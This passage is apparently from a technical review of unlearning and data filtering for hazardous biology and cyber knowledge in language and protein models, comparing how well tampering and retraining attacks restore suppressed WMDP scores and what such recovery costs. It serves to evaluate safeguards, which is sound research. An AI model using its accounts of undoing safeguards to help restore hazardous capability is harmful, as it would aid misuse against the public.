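RMU and LLMU might just be weak methods. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B Instruct and then tried six ways of tampering with each result. Some disturbed or cut parts of the network, and others briefly fine-tuned it on biology papers or Wikipedia text. The table gives biology scores after unlearning and again after whichever tampering worked best. The original model reached 71% under the same treatment, which is 46 points above chance, so the fourth column divides each model's above-chance score by 46. MT-Bench, the conversation test, tests whether the model still worked after unlearning, and the original scored 7.8.

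| Method | Unlearned | After tampering | Share of original's above-chance score | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 25 | 67 | 91% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26 | 57 | 70% | 6.8 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32 | 64 | 85% | 7.1 |
| Representation Noising (RepNoise) | 29 | 65 | 87% | 7.1 |
| Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) | 24 | 71 | 100% | 7.6 |
| Representation Rerouting | 26 | 66 | 89% | 7.6 |
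| Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) | 28 | 36 | 24% | 1.2 |
| PullBack & proJect | 31 | 64 | 85% | 7.8 |

Only TAR stayed low after tampering, and it had ruined the model's ability to hold a conversation. Representation Rerouting had the best balance of forgetting and general ability among the other seven methods, but tampering still recovered 89%. Automated searches for prompts that would reveal the knowledge were much less effective than tampering and raised none of the eight models above 39%.

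These figures are weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than Deeb and Roger's. Some of the biology papers came from the forget set, so part of the gain may be new learning. But the models were given so little text that new learning is unlikely to explain most of the gain.

### Could retraining have taught the answers?

Retraining on text that doesn't contain the answers might still raise a score by giving the model practice with the test format. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had gone through nine unlearning or tamper-resistance methods, and every one passed 60% on the biology questions. But the unmodified model also passed 60% after retraining, up from 48.2%. It had no suppressed knowledge to recover, so its gain of at least 11.8 points came from practice or new facts. The suppressed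 models started between 20% and 34% and gained far more, but it would be a mistake to count their whole gain as recovered knowledge. This is why the recovery rate has the retrained original model in its denominator.

Even with that control, a model that had lost the facts could learn from practice questions to choose the longest answer, a shortcut that scores 46% in biology, and its higher score would look like recovered knowledge. To detect this, researchers would have to give the same practice to a model that never knew the facts. Deeb and Roger did so for the birthdays but not for their WMDP questions.

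Other results make this explanation unlikely for the main finding. Models also recovered event dates after retraining, and answer length can't reveal the right year because the years are all equally long. Doshi and Stickland retrained their models on web pages of ordinary prose, not practice questions, and biology scores returned to between 65.7% and 72.7%, about 20 points above what the shortcut alone would produce. A score near 50% after retraining is much harder to interpret because the shortcut could account for most or all of it.

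The model might also work out the missing facts from related ones in the retraining text. Deeb and Roger removed overlapping questions from WMDP for this reason. They note that the method does not work for skills such as programming, because practice on some tasks improves performance on others. Much of what makes a model dangerous in cybersecurity is skill of that kind, so their test cannot show whether unlearning removed it.

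### A fresh model trained on an unlearned model's outputs

Retraining is a useful test only if it does not restore every suppressed model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) produced models that retraining does not quickly restore. They used distillation, which trains one model (the student) to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher).

Their first experiment used small language models, with Korean standing in for the hazardous knowledge. The team trained one model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and another, the oracle, only on English. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle until the two models' outputs were almost identical on both English and Korean text, and did the same with a student that started from random weights. When the team then trained all three models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned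 it much faster than the oracle, while the student was about as slow as the oracle. They found the same pattern in an arithmetic experiment, where multiplication and division were the skills to remove.

This is the clearest demonstration that a test score cannot show whether knowledge is gone. The bilingual model almost perfectly imitated a model that had never learned Korean, but it could still learn Korean more easily than the fresh student could, because the student had never been trained to predict Korean well.

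In practice there is no oracle to imitate, so Lee and colleagues next used unlearned models as teachers. The fresh students relearned far more slowly than their teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The results depended on the quality of the teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, the RMU teacher kept 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on the skills to be removed, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the best method. The RMU teacher's student was also less resistant to relearning.

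Training a student from scratch is expensive, so the team also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it by distillation:

θ_damaged = (1 − *α*) · θ_unlearned + *α* · *β* · *N*

*N* is random noise, *β* sets its scale, and *α* controls how much of the old model remains. At *α* = 0 nothing changes, and at *α* = *β* = 1 the student starts from random weights. Larger values of *α* slowed relearning and required more computation for the repair. At its strongest setting, the method produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation needed for retraining.

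The results on WMDP were weaker. Lee and colleagues applied a mild version (*α* = 0.25, without noise) to Gemma 2 2B. It slowed relearning in both biology and cybersecurity but lowered MMLU by an average of 4.88%, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. They think the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. They may be right, but so far the strong result comes from models of 100 to 300 million parameters and knowledge that is easy to separate from the rest.

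### Newer methods that aim to resist retraining

Much of the work since 2025 tries to make unlearning withstand retraining without building a new model, but in many tests it still fails. For example, *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that retraining on forget-set text raised the biology score of a Zephyr model unlearned with NPO from 26% to 51%, and that the paper's own method prevents this recovery.

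The strongest results under Deeb and Roger's test come from Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They looked at which directions in a model's activations change during unlearning. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation between texts, and many minor ones account for the rest. Unlearning mainly changed the dominant directions, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change. Under simplifying assumptions, they derive

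share reversed along direction *k* ≈ 1 − exp(−*c* · σₖ² · *T*)

where σₖ² is the variance along that direction, *T* the amount of retraining and *c* a constant. High variance means fast reversal. Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), therefore subtracts the dominant directions before computing the forget loss, which pushes the changes into the minor ones.

MCU works best on top of CIR, a related method from *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025). CIR removes the common directions from each weight update instead of from the loss. The table shows scores on the held-out facts for Llama 3.1 8B, before and after retraining. "MLP Breaking" is a forget loss that pushes the outputs of the feed-forward blocks away from their original direction. The MMLU scores are for the models that unlearned biology.

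| Method | Biology | Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0 | 57.6 | 65.1 |
| RMU | 26.7 → 49.8 | 28.7 → 54.6 | 45.5 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 32.2 → 39.5 | 31.7 → 43.3 | 63.5 |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.3 → 55.8 | 58.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1 → 29.7 | 20.2 → 37.2 | 64.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 31.6 | 64.5 |

The last combination nearly withstands the test in biology and lowers the MMLU score by less than a point. Its biology score also held at 28.0% when the retraining pushed the model's activations towards those of the original model. Results on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B were similar.

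These numbers warrant caution. The biology set has 144 questions, so the held-out fifth contains about 29, each worth more than three points. Xiao and colleagues also score a model by the average probability it gives to the right answer. This can be much lower than the usual score, which is the share of questions where the model's most likely answer is right. A model that always gave the right answer 30% and each wrong one a little less would score 30% instead of 100%. Xiao and colleagues also chose MCU's main setting partly for its low scores after retraining, and they did not report the original model's score after the same retraining. Rosati and colleagues, whose retraining defeated nine other methods, did not test CIR or MCU.

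Methods that resist relearning can also reduce general capability. *SAUL* (2026) compares several methods on Zephyr, all tuned so that the model scores close to chance on WMDP. One designed to resist relearning left the model with 41.4% on MMLU, compared with 53.5% for another robust method.

### Slow relearning without missing knowledge

A model whose hazard score stays low after retraining may lack the knowledge, or it may just be hard to train. Xiao and colleagues' formula for how quickly retraining reverses a change is consistent with both, because it predicts that changes along a low-variance direction reverse slowly but do reverse. They argue separately that retraining on related facts could never reconstruct the minor directions, because those directions differ from one text to the next. If so, the facts might be unrecoverable, but this argument relies on the same simplified model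 of training as the formula.

Rosati and colleagues show that retraining can fail to recover knowledge that is still in a model. Their method, SpecDef, greatly enlarges a few internal values in some of the model's weight matrices and adds layers that cancel the effect. The model's outputs stay the same and its benchmark scores hardly change, but further training breaks it. They applied SpecDef to a Llama model already unlearned with ELM. Retraining raised this model's biology score above 60% without SpecDef, but with SpecDef the score stayed around 20% at every learning rate they tried. SpecDef had removed no knowledge, yet a retraining test would have suggested that the knowledge was gone. They also prove that enlarging the model can restore normal training.

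A weak retraining test can mislead in the same way. TAR stayed at 36% in Che and colleagues' comparison, but a TAR model exceeded 60% when Rosati and colleagues tried a wider range of training settings. Similarly, Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, which its developers designed to resist fine-tuning, and found that the RepNoise model recovered as well as the original model after an extensive search over settings. They also warn that their test could miss knowledge if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, because recovering some facts would then not help recover the others.

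If the score returns after retraining on unrelated text, that is therefore strong evidence that the knowledge was still in the model. A score that stays low is much weaker evidence that the knowledge was gone, especially if the researchers did little to recover it. This evidence is stronger if the model still learns other subjects at a normal speed, because a general block on training would slow those down too. It is strongest when the model relearns the missing subject no faster than a model that was never trained on it. Lee and colleagues could make this comparison because they had trained such a model.

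## What filtered models lack and what restores it

A model trained without hazardous text is the best standard for judging whether unlearning removed anything, but it is itself a suppressed model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained several such models with 6.9 billion parameters, and an unfiltered model of the same design. These are much larger than the models Lee and colleagues used for their comparison.

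### How the Deep Ignorance filter works

The first stage of the filter flags any document that contains two or more terms from a list of 6,178. To build the list, the team had Llama 3.3 70B read 15,231 of the papers behind WMDP's biology part and pick out scientific terms that rarely occur in ordinary text. They then counted how often each term occurred in these papers and in general biology papers, and kept it only if at least 40% of those occurrences were in the WMDP papers.

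The list is deliberately broad and includes "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine" as well as families of dangerous viruses. In a test that included ordinary web pages, it flagged 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. It flagged 8.42% of the roughly 410 million documents in the pretraining data.

The second stage is a small text classifier, ModernBERT-Large, which the team trained on 198,184 labelled documents. It processes only the flagged documents and returns those it classifies as harmless to the training data. Building and running both stages took less than 1% of the computation needed to train one of the models.

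Every model was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from the web, and the last 50 billion came from a mixture with more science and instruction-following data. The "strong" filter used only the term list in both phases and discarded every document it flagged. The "weak" filter did the same in the first phase but added the classifier in the second, which cut the share of documents removed in that phase from 9.36% to 4.96%. Filtering left less text, so the filtered models were trained on some documents twice to reach the same total.

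Like RMU, this filter targets the papers from which experts wrote the WMDP questions, so WMDP scores may overstate its effect.

### What filtering did to the scores

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on their two stricter versions of WMDP's biology section, one with answer choices and one without. The last column gives the average score on MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading.

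| Filter (first phase / second phase) | Choices shown | Choices hidden | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None / none | 42.97 | 36.34 | 44.92 | 56.05 |
| Term list / term list (strong) | 35.37 | 24.44 | 43.21 | 55.53 |
| Term list / both stages (weak) | 33.99 | 26.77 | 44.82 | 57.88 |
| Both stages / both stages | 35.25 | 25.74 | 43.91 | 57.37 |
| Both stages / term list | 36.75 | 25.19 | 43.16 | 56.22 |

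Every filtered model scores about as well as guessing when the choices are hidden, but 9 to 12 points above chance when they are shown. That margin is too large to be luck on 868 questions. With choices shown, the strong filter removed 42% of the twin's above-chance score and the weak filter removed 50%.

Some of the remaining score probably comes from spotting implausible answers. On the 405 questions that other models could answer without reading the question, the strongly filtered model scored 49.14%. The team also searched for changes to the models' internal activations that would bring out correct answers. The changes worked surprisingly well when the answer choices were visible but failed when they were hidden, and the team suspects the changes taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests.

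Unfamiliarity with the test format doesn't explain the low scores. The team trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on 98,764 multiple-choice questions, after removing any that the term list flagged. Both models gained about two points, so the gap between them stayed at about ten.

General ability hardly changed. MMLU fell by 1.7 points under the strong filter and by 0.1 under the weak one, and some loss is expected because MMLU includes virology and biology. The team saw no apparent decline on the 53 subjects left after removing virology, medical genetics and the two biology subjects. Small differences between filters mean little because each result comes from a single model. Even the unfiltered model's score with the answer choices shown varies from 42.97% to 43.55% between the paper's tables.

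On the full set of 1,273 biology questions, the twin scored 52.79%, the strongly filtered model 39.91% and the weakly filtered one 41.16%. This drop of 12 or 13 points is much smaller than the 44.6 points that Yi-34B lost to RMU, partly because the twin was only 28 points above chance. But the filters removed less than half of that margin. In a regression, the filtered models would therefore have much smaller negative residuals than Yi-34B after RMU, even though their developers had removed nearly all the relevant text.

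### Retraining on hazardous and on harmless text

The team then tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models on WMDP's collection of hazardous biology papers. Training ran for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, and went through the collection twice. Two runs updated all the weights, and two updated only small added modules.

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied two safeguards to the matching unfiltered model after training. The first was circuit breaking, which pushes the model's activations on hazardous text away from their original direction. Che and colleagues had tested this method as Representation Rerouting. The second combined circuit breaking with latent adversarial training, which trains the model to withstand disturbances to its own activations. The filtered models resisted retraining better than either safeguarded version throughout the 10,000 steps.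 Earlier safeguards of this kind had usually failed within several hundred steps, so O'Brien and colleagues describe the improvement as more than tenfold.

The team also repeated the retraining with WikiText instead of the hazardous papers. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' hazard scores didn't change.

A failed experiment from the same project shows that a model's score can rise without the model learning facts. The team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers to contain false biology, hoping that training on them would make a model even harder to retrain. Instead, training on the false papers often raised the filtered models' hazard scores. The team thinks the biology vocabulary in the text helped the models exploit cues in the questions. Some of the score that a filtered model regains from real papers could have the same cause.

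### When the prompt supplies the answer

Filtered models lack the facts that were removed from their training data, but they can still use those facts when the prompt supplies them. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 hard multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of hazardous biology papers, then asked each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well, much like the matching unfiltered model.

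Circuit breaking did better here, because it disrupts how a model processes hazardous text wherever that text comes from. A filtered model with added circuit breaking resisted answering even when the abstract contained the answer. No combination of defences worked when the model was retrained on hazardous papers and then asked questions with the abstract supplied.

The result matters for the choice of hazard test. WMDP requires models to answer from memory, so a filtered model scores low. On a test that lets models search the web or consult papers, the same model might score close to the regression line. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can search for the papers may gain little from a model that only repeats their contents, although a model could still help by explaining them.

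### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Removing a whole document because one sentence is hazardous also removes its harmless text. A page on growing vegetables indoors may mention salmonella once, and a document filter has to keep or discard the entire page. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried filtering individual tokens. Their models were too small to have dangerous skills, so the researchers instead tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject.

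The researchers tested two versions of token filtering. Loss masking lets the model read a medical token but doesn't train the model to predict it. Removal also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. To find the medical tokens, they trained a classifier with 224 million parameters on labels derived from the internal signals of a larger model, Gemma 2 9B. For any given loss of medical knowledge, token filtering reduced knowledge of biology less than document filtering did.

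The main result concerns compute. Let *C* be the computation used to train a filtered model. Rathi and Radford find how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well, and call it *C*₀ for this purpose. The slowdown is then

compute slowdown = *C* / *C*₀

For the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, token removal gave a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold. The filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30-fold.

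Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, so training compute grew with about the square of model size. A 7,000-fold difference in compute therefore corresponds to roughly an 84-fold difference in size, so the token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was about as capable in medicine as an unfiltered model with 21 million. For document filtering, the equivalent is about 330 million. The smallest model in their main experiments had 61 million parameters, so the figure of 7,000 probably relies on extrapolating the unfiltered curve below the sizes they trained.

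As the models grew, filtered ones improved at predicting medical text much more slowly than unfiltered ones, and this slowdown increased with model size for both kinds of filtering. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams but showed no noticeable loss on science and other subjects outside biomedicine.

Rathi and Radford measured retraining separately from the slowdown, by training the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers until they predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model. Compared with a model unlearned by RMU, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens, the loss-masked model 3 times as many, and the model with tokens removed 13 times as many. A slowdown of 7,000 does not mean that retraining takes 7,000 times as many tokens.

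The factor of 1.5 is far below the tenfold advantage that O'Brien and colleagues report for document filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. The experiments differ in subject, model size and unlearning method, and one measured answers to test questions while the other measured text prediction. Still, the small factor suggests that document filtering's advantage over unlearning is less dependable than *Deep Ignorance* alone would indicate. Part of the reason may be that a document filter leaves in medical sentences that appear in otherwise harmless documents.

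When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They also warn that the trend with model size could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses or from examples in its prompt.

### Confining a subject to removable parameters

One response to labelling errors is to train on all the data but control where the model stores what it learns. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, call their version selective gradient masking. Before training, they reserve a small part of every layer for the subject they want to remove. In their main experiment, they reserved one of 32 attention heads (which carry information between tokens) and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units in each layer.

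Training then depends on the label of each text. A text normally produces a gradient, which specifies how to change every weight so that the model predicts the text better. For text on the target subject, the method sets the gradient to zero outside the reserved part, so only that part learns from it. For text that is clearly about something else, the method switches the reserved part off, so the rest of the model learns to work without it. Text with no clear label trains the whole model as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero, which should remove the model's knowledge of the subject.

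The method tolerates missed labels because unlabelled text on the subject still mostly changes the reserved part, which has already specialised in that subject. Shilov and colleagues measured this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. When they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, the final model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7% as many. This leakage shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

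In a more realistic test, the team trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, using gradient masking to remove biology. They compared it with models trained on data from two filters, a weak one that dropped only biology articles and a strict one that also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At the same loss on other subjects, the gradient-masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model. Gradient masking needed about 5% more computation than ordinary training.

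They then retrained each model on an even mix of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model.

| Method | Steps to recover | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion tokens in the original training text, or about 137 million tokens. The strictly filtered model therefore needed about two thirds as much biology text as an ordinary model gets in training, and the RMU model needed less than a tenth as much. This is roughly what one would expect if the filtered model had to learn the subject and the RMU model only had to regain access to it.

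The gradient-masked model was also slightly worse at general text, which could have slowed its relearning. To test this, Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same general ability. In the later stages of retraining, the gradient-masked model recovered about as fast as the weakly filtered one. These models are all too small to give meaningful scores on WMDP, so nobody can yet place the method on a plot of hazard against capability. As with REX, one training run would give two points, with and without the reserved part.

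### Filtered protein and genome models

The clearest evidence on size comes from protein language models, which are trained on protein sequences instead of text. They learn to fill in missing amino acids, the building blocks of a protein, and can then estimate how a mutation would affect the protein. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

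Each model was scored by the rank correlation between its predictions about mutations and laboratory measurements. On viral proteins, the correlation rose by 0.196 from the smallest unfiltered model to the largest. It rose by 0.071, or 36% as much, for models trained on data with all viral proteins removed. On non-viral proteins, the filtered models' gain was 99% as large as the unfiltered models' gain.

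Filtered models' scores rise more slowly with size than ordinary models' scores, so the gap widens as models become more capable. In a regression, the filtered models therefore form a line with a shallower slope, rather than the parallel line that an equal reduction in every score would produce. Rathi and Radford saw the same pattern in medicine, and Maiwald and colleagues cite a third study that reports it for language models of up to 5 billion parameters.

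The 36% figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 13% to 60%. Most of the effect comes from one family, the retroviruses. It was the only family in which the largest filtered model was clearly worse at predicting mutations, and it is the family that the unfiltered models predict best. Each model size had only one training run per filter.

Retraining on the removed viral proteins restored nearly all the lost performance. The largest model took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip to match its unfiltered counterpart at filling in viral proteins, which costs 47 to 79 US dollars at 4 dollars an hour. At the same rate, retraining cost about 15 dollars for the 650-million-parameter model and less than 15 cents for the two smallest models. Restoring the largest model's mutation prediction cost roughly 16 to 23 dollars.

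Maiwald and colleagues say that their result on the amount of retraining needed for recovery contradicts Rathi and Radford. As a share of pretraining tokens, the retraining tokens needed grew with model size in the protein models but shrank with model size in the medical experiments. Part of the conflict may come from the denominator. The protein models were all pretrained on the same amount of data, while the larger medical models were pretrained on more than the smaller ones. If a model ten times larger had ten times the pretraining tokens but needs only twice the retraining tokens, its share falls by a factor of five even though recovery takes more retraining.

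Larger protein models learned faster per step, but they also had a larger gap to close, and the larger gap outweighed the faster learning. The balance might be different in language models.

Harmless data improved a filtered model in one experiment. Maiwald and colleagues trained the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins only. Its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model, which implies that the gap was about 0.116. But the same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed 0.091 ahead, so the gap between equally trained models shrank by only about a fifth. Most of the filtered model's improvement came from getting better at the task, which helped both models.

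In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) ran the BioRiskEval tests on Evo 2, a genome model whose developers had excluded viruses that infect plants, animals and other complex organisms from its training data. After 50 steps of training on related species, which took less than an hour on one H100, the model predicted a held-out virus species as accurately as it predicted harmless DNA from its pretraining data. Getting the model to generalize to a different genus, a wider group than a species, was much harder. In one of two virus families, 2,000 steps brought no significant improvement.

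The team also trained linear probes on Evo 2's activations without retraining the model. The probes predicted the effects of viral mutations about as well as an unfiltered protein model did. This suggests that Evo 2 had already learned something useful about viruses from harmless genomes. However, the probes learned from 5,600 measured viral mutations, and there is no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with the filtered one to see how much ability filtering removed. Wei, Siegel and Henderson, in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, add that correlations of around 0.2 are far too weak for reliable misuse.

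### Hidden knowledge and absent knowledge

Filtered and unlearned models can have similar hazard scores, but they respond differently to retraining on unrelated text. Retraining on ten harmless examples restored most of the biology score that Zephyr-7B had lost to RMU, while up to 10,000 steps on Wikipedia articles did not raise the scores of the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*. Unrelated text can restore access to knowledge that a model still has, but it contains few of the facts that a filtered model lacks.

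Retraining on the removed text can also teach a model knowledge it lacks, and retraining a filtered model shows how much text that takes. In the Wikipedia experiment, the strictly filtered model needed about seven times as much biology text as the RMU model, so the RMU model must have kept some of its knowledge.

Slow relearning is easier to interpret in a filtered model than in an unlearned one. An unlearned model may relearn slowly because its developer altered it to block further training, as Rosati and colleagues did with SpecDef. Filtering changes only the training data, so a filtered model has no such block to explain the delay.

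Knowledge filtered out of the training data can still be partly present in the model, because filters miss documents and subjects overlap. Evo 2 learned about viruses from other genomes, and a language model can learn much of the background to virology from ordinary biology. Filtering works best on facts that appear in few documents and that a model could not infer from the rest. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is why filtering works better against scientific knowledge than against behaviour such as toxic language. A model can pick up toxic language from many kinds of text, and filtering out toxic text has sometimes made models easier to manipulate.

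### Is a cheap recovery a weak barrier?

Maiwald and colleagues argue that filtering isn't a durable safeguard if someone can undo it for less than $100. They apply the same reasoning to *Deep Ignorance*, estimating that one full retraining run takes close to 10 hours on an H200 chip and costs about $50.

That estimate is rough because it depends on two assumptions. O'Brien and colleagues report about 17 hours on two chips, and Maiwald and colleagues assume that this covered all four runs. If it covered only one, the cost would be 170 dollars. Maiwald and colleagues also assume that 10,000 steps are enough to recover the lost performance, but O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as still resistant at that point, so full recovery could cost more. Even a cost several times higher would not stop a determined attacker, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps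 of retraining could run a few thousand more for very little money.

They reply that besides computing time, an attacker needs the right text and enough skill to train a model on it. They note that more than $200,000 was spent on WMDP and its datasets, and estimate that good retraining data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts. Material on real weapons might be harder to collect than WMDP's relatively harmless substitute.

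The reply has some merit, but the comparison with WMDP overstates it. Much of that money went to writing and checking thousands of exam questions, which an attacker wouldn't need. The text used for retraining consisted of published papers. Choosing them took expertise, but a classifier that helps a developer find and remove hazardous papers could in principle help someone else collect them. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody understands well how the effort spent collecting such text relates to its effect on a model.

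The reply is even weaker for protein models. Maiwald and colleagues left out the cost of finding and preparing sequences because most of the relevant ones are public. They conclude that filtering may need to be combined with controls on access to the models or the data. The Evo 2 results indicate that data controls would have to be broad, since withholding a single species achieves little if its close relatives remain available, and withholding a whole genus does considerably more.

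Larger models may also cost more to restore. The cost of restoring the protein models rose three- to sixfold between 650 million and 3 billion parameters, roughly in proportion to their size. If that continued, restoring a model 100 times larger than the biggest one would cost roughly $5,000 to $8,000, though no one has tested this. That would still be a small sum for a well-funded group, but too much for a casual user who also has to find the data.

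## Finding the suppressed models in a sample

Tables of benchmark scores rarely mark which models are suppressed, so an analyst has to find them. The easiest first check is to read what each developer has published. The analyst can then compare scores across subjects, question formats and related models, and after that check for refusals. The regression's outlier statistics come last because they can show that a model is unusual but not why.

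### Model cards and checkpoint names

Most unlearned models are research versions of a public model, and their names often include the method, such as RMU, NPO or ELM. The hosting page usually lists the parent model too. A sample can also include filtered research models, since O'Brien and colleagues released theirs openly. Any model built from a suppressed one needs the same label. For example, a filtered model fine-tuned for conversation still lacks the knowledge, but whoever fine-tuned it may not mention the filter.

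Commercial models are harder to label. OpenAI has made the clearest disclosures. Its *GPT-4o System Card* lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) material among the data that its classifiers filter out. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says OpenAI reused those filters for its two open models, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". An analyst can therefore label all three models as filtered. But OpenAI gives no list of topics, no count of removed documents and no scores for an otherwise identical unfiltered model, so outsiders can't tell how large the effect should be.

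OpenAI also tried to make gpt-oss-120b dangerous by fine-tuning it on biology, and concluded that the model still fell short of the company's "High" risk threshold. This result doesn't show how much the filter contributed, because there is no otherwise identical model trained without it.

OpenAI's 2026 documents are vaguer and leave open whether the newer models went through anything like GPT-4o's filters. The data section of the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives sexual material, including material involving minors, as the only example of harmful content that OpenAI's classifiers screen for. The data section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions filtering in general and gives only personal information as an example. The *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which European law requires, reports filtering "for quality and safety" and names no hazardous subject.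 The form for this summary has a field for the removal of illegal content, but developers can complete it without mentioning papers on pathogens, since most of those are legal.

In Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove CBRN text, then pretrained models with and without the removed documents. Filtering lowered the WMDP score from 33.7% to 30.8%, a third of the way to chance, with no significant loss on MMLU. They did not identify any released Claude model as filtered. On its Transparency Hub, last updated in July 2026, Anthropic mentions only filters for child sexual abuse material and "other safety filters", which it applies to some of its datasets.

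Some frontier models were probably trained on data filtered for biology without being publicly labeled as such. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *2025 in Review* that SecureBio supplied lists of dangerous biological topics for filtering pretraining data, and that these lists contributed to the design of "several frontier models", which they don't name. In *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, Goldman (2025) quotes Stella Biderman, who heads the lab EleutherAI and worked on *Deep Ignorance*, on whether the big companies filter: "who knows if they do it". O'Brien writes in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that he has seen little about data filtering from developers of open-source models.

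A hazard score can also be low because the model was tested with safeguards on and refused, so an analyst should not put such scores in the same column as scores measured without safeguards. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* compared developers' practice in early 2025. OpenAI had published results for o1 both with and without safeguards. Anthropic had tested versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that refused less, without defining how much less, and gave no results with safeguards on. Google had reported only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5. Meta had stated only that it had not detected a meaningful uplift to malicious actors from Llama 3.1 405B.

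After this reading, each model should be labeled suppressed, unmodified or unknown. Most commercial models will be unknown. Residuals can reveal only models that are more suppressed than the rest of the sample, so if many commercial models went through similar filters, the fitted line already includes the effect and none of them will stand out.

### Residuals in different subjects

Suppression targets particular subjects, so a suppressed model should have a large negative residual in those subjects and an ordinary one elsewhere. The unlearned Yi-34B clearly fits this pattern. For each test, the predictions below come from a separate line fitted to the same three unmodified models as in the earlier worked example, with MMLU as the capability index.

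| Test | Predicted | Actual | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 74.9 | 30.7 | −44.2 |
| WMDP cyber | 50.6 | 29.0 | −21.6 |
| WMDP chemistry | 57.0 | 55.4 | −1.6 |
| MMLU virology | 54.2 | 22.3 | −31.9 |
| MMLU college biology | 86.0 | 84.0 | −2.0 |

Three models are too few to give precise predictions, but the differences are far larger than any plausible error. The virology row is especially useful because developers have little reason to remove introductory virology. A model that scores well on college biology but very badly on virology has probably lost its knowledge of virology as a side effect of unlearning.

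A generally weak model has low hazard scores in every subject, but its capability index is also low, so its residuals are ordinary. If the index overstates a model's ability, perhaps because the developer trained the model on the benchmark questions, the residuals will be negative in every subject the developer didn't train for, including harmless ones such as law.

The right comparison subject depends on what the developer tried to remove. Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry knowledge, so chemistry works as a control for their models. Chemistry would be a poor control for gpt-oss, because OpenAI's filters also covered chemical hazards, so cybersecurity would be a better choice for that model.

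This check misses suppression that damages everything, as SSD did to Zephyr-7B. The resulting model lies within two points of the line in cybersecurity as well as biology, so only its name or documentation would reveal that someone had tried to remove anything.

### Question formats and related models

Hiding the answer choices makes a filtered model easier to recognise. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models fell to about chance without the choices, while the matching unfiltered model stayed 11 points above chance. Weak ordinary models may also fall to chance in this format, so a score near chance suggests filtering only if models of similar general capability score higher.

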